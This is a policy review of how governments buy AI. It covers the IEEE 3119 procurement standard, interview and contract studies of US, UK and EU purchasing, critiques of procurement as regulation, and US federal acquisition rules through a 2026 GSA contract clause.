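The standard could also worsen a problem the primer describes, which is that elaborate rules favour large vendors. It runs to 177 pages, and each additional document a buyer requests costs a start-up proportionally more than it costs an established contractor. A buyer could reduce this disadvantage by requesting fewer documents when a system poses little risk.

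The standard's stated scope, purpose and keywords do not mention Indigenous governments, though these governments can use it like any other government entity. It offers them a better way to evaluate somebody else's product, but it doesn't give them control over their own infrastructure, which was a concern in the primer.

### From all government AI to commercial products

The original scope, on IEEE SA's project page, covered AI systems that governments bought, developed themselves, or developed with companies. The notice in Roza (2024), *IEEE P3119 IEEE Draft Standard for the Procurement of Artificial Intelligence*, shows that this was still the official scope in December 2024. But the notice's abstract already limited the draft to commercial off-the-shelf systems under a formal contract.

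The published standard resolves the contradiction in favour of the narrower scope. IEEE now limits it to commercial AI products and services, says the standard gives no specific guidance on in-house or joint development, and excludes AI that procurement staff use as a buying tool. IEEE probably chose the narrower scope because an agency that builds its own software has no vendor to evaluate and no contract to negotiate or monitor, so half of the six steps would not apply.

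The change still leaves out systems that worry critics. SweetREX, the tool for reviewing housing regulations, would probably fall outside the standard because nobody sold it as a commercial product. ALERT, which the USDA commissioned, is harder to classify. It would count as either a commercial product or joint development, depending on how much the agency helped design it.

The standard also requires a formal contract, so it may not cover the free pilots that Waters herself has warned about. She told NASPO that these pilots can be dangerous because an agency may come to depend on a product without any public deliberation.

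The scope narrowed to commercial products, but the intended audience grew. The draft was meant to help "agencies" adapt their purchasing, while the published version refers to "organizations". IEEE SA now recommends the standard to public and private buyers. Sloane had hoped that public requirements would trickle down to the private market. IEEE offers the standard to companies directly, though following it is voluntary.

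### Trials, price and uptake

Before publication, Waters and Miller tried to test the draft with public agencies in a regulatory sandbox, a controlled setting where an agency can try new methods under looser legal constraints. They approached 12 agencies, according to *New IEEE Standard Aims to Strengthen AI Procurement with Sandbox Testing Approach*, Sumability's summary of their IEEE Spectrum article. Two were promising, an EU agency and a consortium of UK local governments, but both would have needed lengthy approvals.

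Ten of the twelve came to little even though the agencies were being offered help with a problem many of them have, which suggests that the task was difficult. The group did form a partnership in 2024, according to Ground News' *What to Look Out For When Acquiring AI Systems* (2025), so some kind of trial may have followed. The draft had five processes when Waters and Miller were looking for partners, and by December 2024 it had gained a sixth, solicitation preparation.

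A trial of this kind can show whether officials understand the steps and have time for them. To find out whether the standard protects anybody, researchers would need to compare purchases made with and without it, and follow the systems long enough to see whether they harmed anyone. The standard was published in 2025, so there has been little time to gather such evidence.

The primer was free, but readers have to buy the standard. One reseller charges about $179 for a digital copy, and the draft was also sold. That price is trivial for a city about to sign a large contract, but it matters more to a tenants' group that wants to check whether the city took the steps it promised.

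IEEE also sells a self-paced online course on the standard, which takes four to five hours and includes a copy of the standard. IEEE gave the European price as about €430. Waters and Miller know the standard best, but they also have an interest in its success, because the AI Procurement Lab, a nonprofit they founded, collaborated on the course. The course goes a small way toward meeting the primer's call for talent. One participant, from the drug company GSK, liked it but called it "more of a teaser". IEEE was still promoting the standard and the course in April 2026, when it held a webinar called *Mastering Responsible Procurement of AI (RP‑AI)* (IEEE SA, 2026).

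The closest thing to a documented adoption of IEEE 3119 is a recommendation made in Australia, not a purchase that followed the six steps. Two staff members of the Queensland Ambulance Service took the course, briefed the service's executive committee and recommended the standard as a foundation for its AI and procurement practices, according to a colleague's testimonial on the IEEE SA page that sells the course.

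Researchers have begun to cite the standard, for example in *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), a study of what vendors report about the AI they sell to government. The standard also competes with other guidance. The Federation of American Scientists' *How State Should Purchase AI to Ensure Accountable Use* (2026) recommends that US states review riskier systems more strictly, require fact sheets from vendors, and adopt standard contract clauses based on the free risk framework from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency. Waters herself pointed NASPO's listeners to the GovAI Coalition, a network of US public agencies, for policies and fact sheets they could adapt. An official with no budget for standards will probably start with the coalition's materials.

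### Sloane's work after the primer

After 2021, Sloane's work on government AI was mostly not about purchasing. In December 2023 she, Abigail Jacobs and Emanuel Moss submitted a comment to the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that oversees federal agencies, on its guidelines for carrying out President Biden's executive order on AI. The comment covered more than procurement, but it is related to her earlier work because rules for how agencies use AI also affect what they can buy.

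The same is true of *A systematic review of regulatory strategies and transparency mandates in AI regulation*, a 2025 paper by Sloane and E. Wüllhorst that covers Europe and North America. Without a transparency mandate, a city that wants to know how a product works must negotiate with the vendor for the information, and a small city may not have the leverage. If a law requires every vendor to disclose it, small cities get it too. Such laws could therefore help the agencies of most concern in the primer, including those that will never buy a copy of IEEE 3119.

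Sloane's work on audits is closer to what a buyer does when evaluating a product. In 2022 she and six colleagues published an audit, *Resume Format, LinkedIn URLs and Other Unexpected Influences on AI Personality Prediction in Hiring*. An agency considering personality-prediction software could repeat the audit's file-format test before signing a contract. With Moss, she has also compared algorithmic audits with impact assessments. Her October 2025 CV lists no second publication specifically about procurement.

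## What studies of actual purchases show (2023 to 2026)

The primer drew largely on expert discussions. For *Legacy Procurement Practices Shape How U.S. Cities Govern AI* (Johnson, Silva and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and the University of Pittsburgh interviewed 19 employees who do the buying in seven US cities, between December 2023 and June 2024. They cite the primer and describe their work as the first empirical study of how US cities' purchasing practices shape public-sector AI.

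The researchers started with professional contacts in four cities, who led them to others. They invited eight cities, and seven agreed to take part. Within each city, employees introduced them to colleagues. Recruiting through contacts was probably the only way to get frank answers, since one participant's department was wary of researchers it didn't know. But it skewed the sample towards large cities, as the authors acknowledge. Ten of the 19 participants worked in cities with more than 500,000 residents, and only three in cities with fewer than 200,000. Most worked in IT or innovation, though a director of procurement and a sourcing specialist also took part. The researchers did not interview vendors or residents.

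The results may therefore overstate how prepared American local governments are. Employees of smaller cities were more likely to feel unprepared, and there are far more small cities than large ones.

Five of the seven cities could not build AI themselves. All seven used AI from outside, including gunshot detectors, licence plate readers and chatbots. One employee believed their city had never bought any AI, but colleagues said it had.

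### Below the purchase threshold

Johnson and colleagues found a formal process much like the one described in the primer. In one city, ten evaluators scored each bid from 1 to 15 on criteria such as the project plan and the team's qualifications. IT staff typically checked whether software was secure, easy to use and compatible with the city's other systems. They did not usually check whether the software's predictions were valid, because ordinary software reviews assume that a program does what its makers intended.

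But much of the AI never went through this process. Cities let employees spend up to a certain amount with a government purchasing card, without inviting bids or negotiating a contract. Olivia, a procurement director (all the names are pseudonyms), said these thresholds exist to "triage risk" by dollar value. That makes sense for desks, where a mistake on a larger purchase costs more, but it works badly for AI because even a free tool can pose risks. In one city an employee used a free transcription tool that could have passed residents' information to its maker, which might then have used the information to improve its models.

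Cities also acquired AI through research partnerships, gifts and updates to software they already had. Some "piggybacked" on a contract that another government had negotiated, often without adding terms of their own. Johnson and colleagues conclude that most AI reaches cities outside formal bidding, but they did not count purchases. Their interviews are better evidence that these routes are common than that they account for a majority. A better RFP would not affect a tool that an employee buys with a card, and IEEE 3119 would not cover it either, because the standard requires a formal contract.

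Some cities had closed the gap. Mari's city sent anything involving a vendor, including donations, through a central review. Three cities had set up a separate AI review, and some sorted systems by risk instead of price. One reviewer could approve a low-risk tool by the next day and spend the time saved on systems that might affect people's rights or safety. Sorting by risk uses scarce experts better than a dollar limit does, but it depends on employees telling the reviewers what they want to use.

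### The gift to New Orleans

The primer cites Palantir's software in New Orleans because nobody told Kentrell Hickerson's lawyers about it, but does not mention that Palantir had donated the software. Johnson, Silva and Heidari (2025) explain in *Want Accountable AI in Government?* that the donation mattered because New Orleans did not treat gifts as purchases, so the agreement did not trigger the usual checks, such as debate and approval by the city council. Council members and other key officials did not know about the partnership. The public learned only in 2018 that the police had been using the software to decide where to send officers.

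The primer's advice on defining a need, listening to communities and making vendors disclose their assumptions is hard to apply to this case because it mostly depends on a formal purchasing process. Here there were no bids to compare and no price for the council to approve. The primer's proposal for public registers of systems already in use would have been more useful, provided the police had entered this one. A rule like the one in Mari's city would have helped sooner, because it requires a contract and a description of the work even for a gift.

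Neither would have guaranteed a different result, because a council can debate predictive policing and still approve it. But the defence lawyers would have been much more likely to find out that the software existed.

### What better paperwork leaves unsolved

Even cities that asked vendors the right questions struggled to evaluate the answers. The GovAI Coalition, a network of public agencies, has a fact sheet covering training data, test conditions and performance, and several cities had adopted questions from it. Jennifer, who manages a city's privacy programme, said she asked for a model's R-squared, which measures how much of the variation in outcomes the model accounts for, but did not know what value was good enough. Vendors also tested their products on their own data, so cities could not easily compare scores.

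In *AI Procurement Checklists*, Zick, Kortz and colleagues (2024) compare such checklists to a flight safety checklist, which is useful only when a pilot or flight engineer carries it out. A workshop reported by Wired-Gov found that buyers rarely ask for model cards, which summarize how a model works and performs, largely because most would not know how to read them.

Cities without AI rules were worse off. One team bought a chatbot service without considering that it might generate false information. Vendors did not volunteer information about such risks, and their sales demonstrations shaped what officials thought the products could do.

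Many vendors invoked intellectual property to avoid completing fact sheets, and some would not break down accuracy by demographic group. One exception was a drone company that disclosed where its product was inaccurate, and the city decided not to fly the drones there.

When a vendor withheld information, a city's options depended on who had the authority to reject the purchase. Rebecca, whose city council had made AI reviews mandatory, turned down a product after the vendor called basic information about its model's performance "proprietary". In other cities, reviewers could object to a purchase but not block it, and many purchases went ahead. AI was even harder to refuse in products already under contract. One city stopped paying for Zoom because of its AI notetaker, but six participants described struggling to switch off AI features in essential software.

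After a purchase, it was often unclear who should check that the system worked. Hana's department wanted to know whether its gunshot detector was still effective. The vendor supplied neither evaluations nor advice on how to do them, so the staff invented their own measures. Seven participants thought the vendor should do the monitoring. Johnson and colleagues believe governments should do most of it, and they are probably right, because a vendor has little reason to report that its product is failing. But cities would then have to pay for the work, and several employees doubted that they had the capacity.

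Three participants regretted contract terms only after a system had caused harm. Another city was struggling to reach its vendor when it discovered that its contract entitled it to five support calls.

### Counting clauses in state contracts

Interviews depend on officials' memories, so contracts are a more direct record of what officials obtained. In *How State Governments Should Purchase AI*, a Federation of American Scientists memo that recommends standard contract clauses, Kim and Kesari (2026) classified 3,771 provisions in 215 AI contracts from California, Florida and Utah. The last two columns of the table below are calculated from their percentages.

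| Type of provision | Share | Approximate number | Average per contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard boilerplate | 77% | 2,900 | 13.5 |
| Transparency, such as audit rights | 5.3% | 200 | 0.9 |
| Cybersecurity | 3.0% | 113 | 0.5 |
| Fairness and accountability, such as bias testing | 2.4% | 90 | 0.4 |

The percentages alone prove little, because most of any contract is boilerplate. The counts are more informative, since 90 fairness provisions across 215 contracts means that at least about 125 contracts had none.

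The count does not measure how strong a provision is. One clear right to audit a system may protect people better than several vague promises of fairness. Kim and Kesari also class indemnification as boilerplate, although it can settle who pays when an algorithm discriminates. A vendor manager in the city study negotiated this point, asking whether the vendor would cover the city if someone sued it for bias. Some useful protection may therefore be in the 77%. The count also does not show whether an agency ever used its rights, and it leaves out tools that came without a negotiated contract.

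Gaps in these contracts can spread from state to state. The Electronic Privacy Information Center collected a separate set of about 600 state AI contracts, which lasted seven years on average. More than four in five came through NASPO's cooperative purchasing programme, in which one state runs the competition and negotiates the terms, and others adopt them. This saves work and can increase bargaining power, but a clause that the lead state omits will also be missing from the other states' contracts.

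Kim and Kesari report that neither the original contract for MiDAS, Michigan's system for detecting unemployment fraud, nor the $78 million contract for its replacement had meaningful provisions for bias testing, algorithmic transparency or independent audits. They argue that such clauses could have exposed the false accusations early. This is plausible, but the clauses would only have given the agency the right to examine the system, and someone would still have had to do so.

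The memo recommends IEEE 3119 as a ready-made framework, which a group of states could turn into model clauses within a year.

### Similar complaints in Britain and the EU

Anna Ida Hudig, Emma Marlene Kallina and Jatinder Singh interviewed buyers, vendors and procurement experts in the UK and the EU for a 2026 paper. A summary of the paper by the AI firm OwnYourAI, *Enterprise AI Analysis*, lists 16 participants. Many were consultants, researchers or advisers, and only a few worked in government at the time. These participants could compare many public bodies, but most were further from day-to-day purchasing than the American employees. Hudig and her colleagues caution that the findings are "not statistically generalisable", as quoted in CHI 2026 map's review of the paper, *It’s Just a Wild, Wild West*.

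The two studies agree surprisingly closely despite the differences in law. In Europe too, governments often acquired AI informally, through updates to existing services or inside products such as vehicles and traffic lights. Pilot projects stayed below financial thresholds and then continued indefinitely. Buyers lacked the skill to question vendors, and the summary mentions an "inferiority complex" towards technology companies. Large suppliers benefited from complicated tenders and framework contracts, which set terms in advance with a chosen group of suppliers.

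The paper proposes six "promising procurement practices":

- setting out a clear vision for AI, with guidance that staff can apply
- sharing knowledge and collaborating across public bodies
- training staff and building teams from several disciplines
- defining the problem or desired outcome before choosing a solution
- planning how systems will interact, and how the buyer can reuse or leave them
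- checking quality throughout the purchase and the life of the contract

Much of this is close to what the primer recommended in 2021. The more distinctive suggestions are practical, such as reusing open-source systems and buying jointly in groups. Joint buying could give small agencies the leverage that American cities lacked, although the NASPO contracts show that it can also spread weak terms. All six suggestions are fairly called "promising" but remain unproven, since they come from interviews and the researchers did not compare the results of purchases that followed them with the results of others.

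### Can a buyer act as a regulator?

Albert Sanchez-Graells, a professor at the University of Bristol, thinks governments should give someone other than buyers the job of making public-sector AI responsible. *Responsibly Buying Artificial Intelligence* (2024), his article on British policy, calls the belief that buyers can do it a "regulatory hallucination". In a review on Jotwell, the legal scholar Orla Lynskey identifies two assumptions that the article rejects.

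One assumption is that a procurement office can restrain the department it buys for, but the office normally works for that department and may be part of it. The other is that the buyer makes the rules and the vendor follows them. If the law doesn't specify what "fair" or "explainable" requires, the buyer has to borrow an industry standard or let the vendor interpret the words and so decide much of what the contract means.

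Sanchez-Graells's University of Bristol policy brief, *Guaranteeing public sector adoption of trustworthy AI*, adds that public buyers have a conflict of interest because they want the systems in use, and that hiring consultants to make up for missing skills increases the risk. The brief calls for an independent authority that would certify standards and license AI before public bodies could deploy it.

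*Procuring AI is a risky activity* (2024), an essay on the website of the procurement reform group Open Contracting Partnership, compares buying AI with buying toys. Nobody expects a school to test the paint on the toys it buys, because standards and independent testing already cover that. AI has no settled standards, and a test done in one setting may reveal little about another.

The American interviews support most of this. Jennifer's department could not tell a good score from a bad one, reviewers without a veto lost arguments inside their own governments, and vendors refused requests. Rebecca's success is only a partial counterexample, because it depended on a rule that elected officials had adopted. In *Some further thoughts on setting procurement up to fail*, Sanchez-Graells also questions whether buyers know enough to specify the standards, which is a problem for Sloane's hope that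 public requirements will spread through the market.

Sloane and her co-authors had also warned against relying on procurement alone, so they disagree with Sanchez-Graells less than it may seem. The remaining difference is that they wanted to make purchasing a better instrument of accountability alongside others, while he wants to remove its regulatory role.

Supporters of procurement reform have a good case that it can happen sooner than legislation. Kim and Kesari point out that states can change their contracts without passing new AI laws, which are difficult to enact. In polling cited by the Open Contracting Partnership (2025), more than 60% of public servants had already experimented with AI, but only 35% had received any guidance.

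Tech Policy Press' *The Power of the Collective Purse* argues that local governments have weak bargaining power only when they act alone. The GovAI Coalition now has members in about 900 agencies, and it bars vendors from its procurement committee, which partly addresses the worry about capture. The Open Contracting Partnership also wants agencies to use more flexible purchasing methods that make it easier for smaller vendors to compete, as Georgia did when it assembled a pool of nineteen AI service providers. More competition makes it easier for an agency to turn down a vendor, though small companies can be as secretive as large ones.

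These replies justify improving purchases now, but they do not give buyers a regulator's powers. Several employees in the city study were frustrated at having to bargain for things they thought all vendors should have to provide, such as information about how they would use residents' data. A law could set that minimum, but buyers would still have to judge whether a product suited their own city, which would be hard for a national regulator to do.

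### Federal rules since 2024

The case for purchasing power also depends on the buyer wanting what reformers want. In 2024, under President Biden, the White House Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued M-24-18, a memorandum on responsible AI acquisition. On January 23, 2025, President Trump ordered OMB to revise it to fit a policy of sustaining "America's global AI dominance", according to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025). That April, OMB's *Driving Efficient Acquisition of Artificial Intelligence in Government* (2025), known as M-25-22, rescinded and replaced the Biden memorandum.

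Officials presented the change as a way to speed up slow purchasing, for which the White House (2025) blamed "unnecessary bureaucracy". But the administration kept some safeguards. A companion memorandum requires human oversight and a remedy or appeal for people affected by high-impact AI, according to the National Law Review. Agencies must stop using any high-impact system that does not meet the minimum requirements, and must publicly justify any waiver.

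The newest rule is a contract clause from the General Services Administration (GSA), which arranges purchases for much of the federal government. Palantir, Microsoft, Nvidia and other companies objected to parts of the drafts, including their "unbiased AI principles" (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). GSA then removed most of that language. The final version asks vendors to make "reasonable efforts" to have their language models answer factual questions accurately and objectively (Will, 2026, *GSA issued an AI acquisition policy for new contracts*).

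The clause took effect on October 19, 2026, and remains policy until GSA withdraws it or writes it into regulation. GSA took comments on two drafts but began using the clause before formal rulemaking, so Mulligan and Bamberger's complaint about making policy through contracts still applies.

The GSA clause requires vendors to report within seven days any material change that makes a model substantially more biased or less safe, and it lets the government suspend a model at any time. It also overrides conflicting terms of service, as the law firm Wiley explains in *GSA Releases Final Language of AI Contract Clause* (2026). Many city officials would like to have these terms. But the clause applies only to products in which a large language model is a material feature, so it would not cover an older kind of fraud detector like ALERT.

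The government also reserves the right to test models for "bias, truthfulness, safety, unsolicited ideological content, and other factors determined by the Government". An administration could use that power to look for racial discrimination or for left-wing chatbots, depending on which worried it. Harper (2026) reports in *Pentagon issues guidance on AI procurements* that the Pentagon has already issued purchasing guidance to support the president's directives on "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality".
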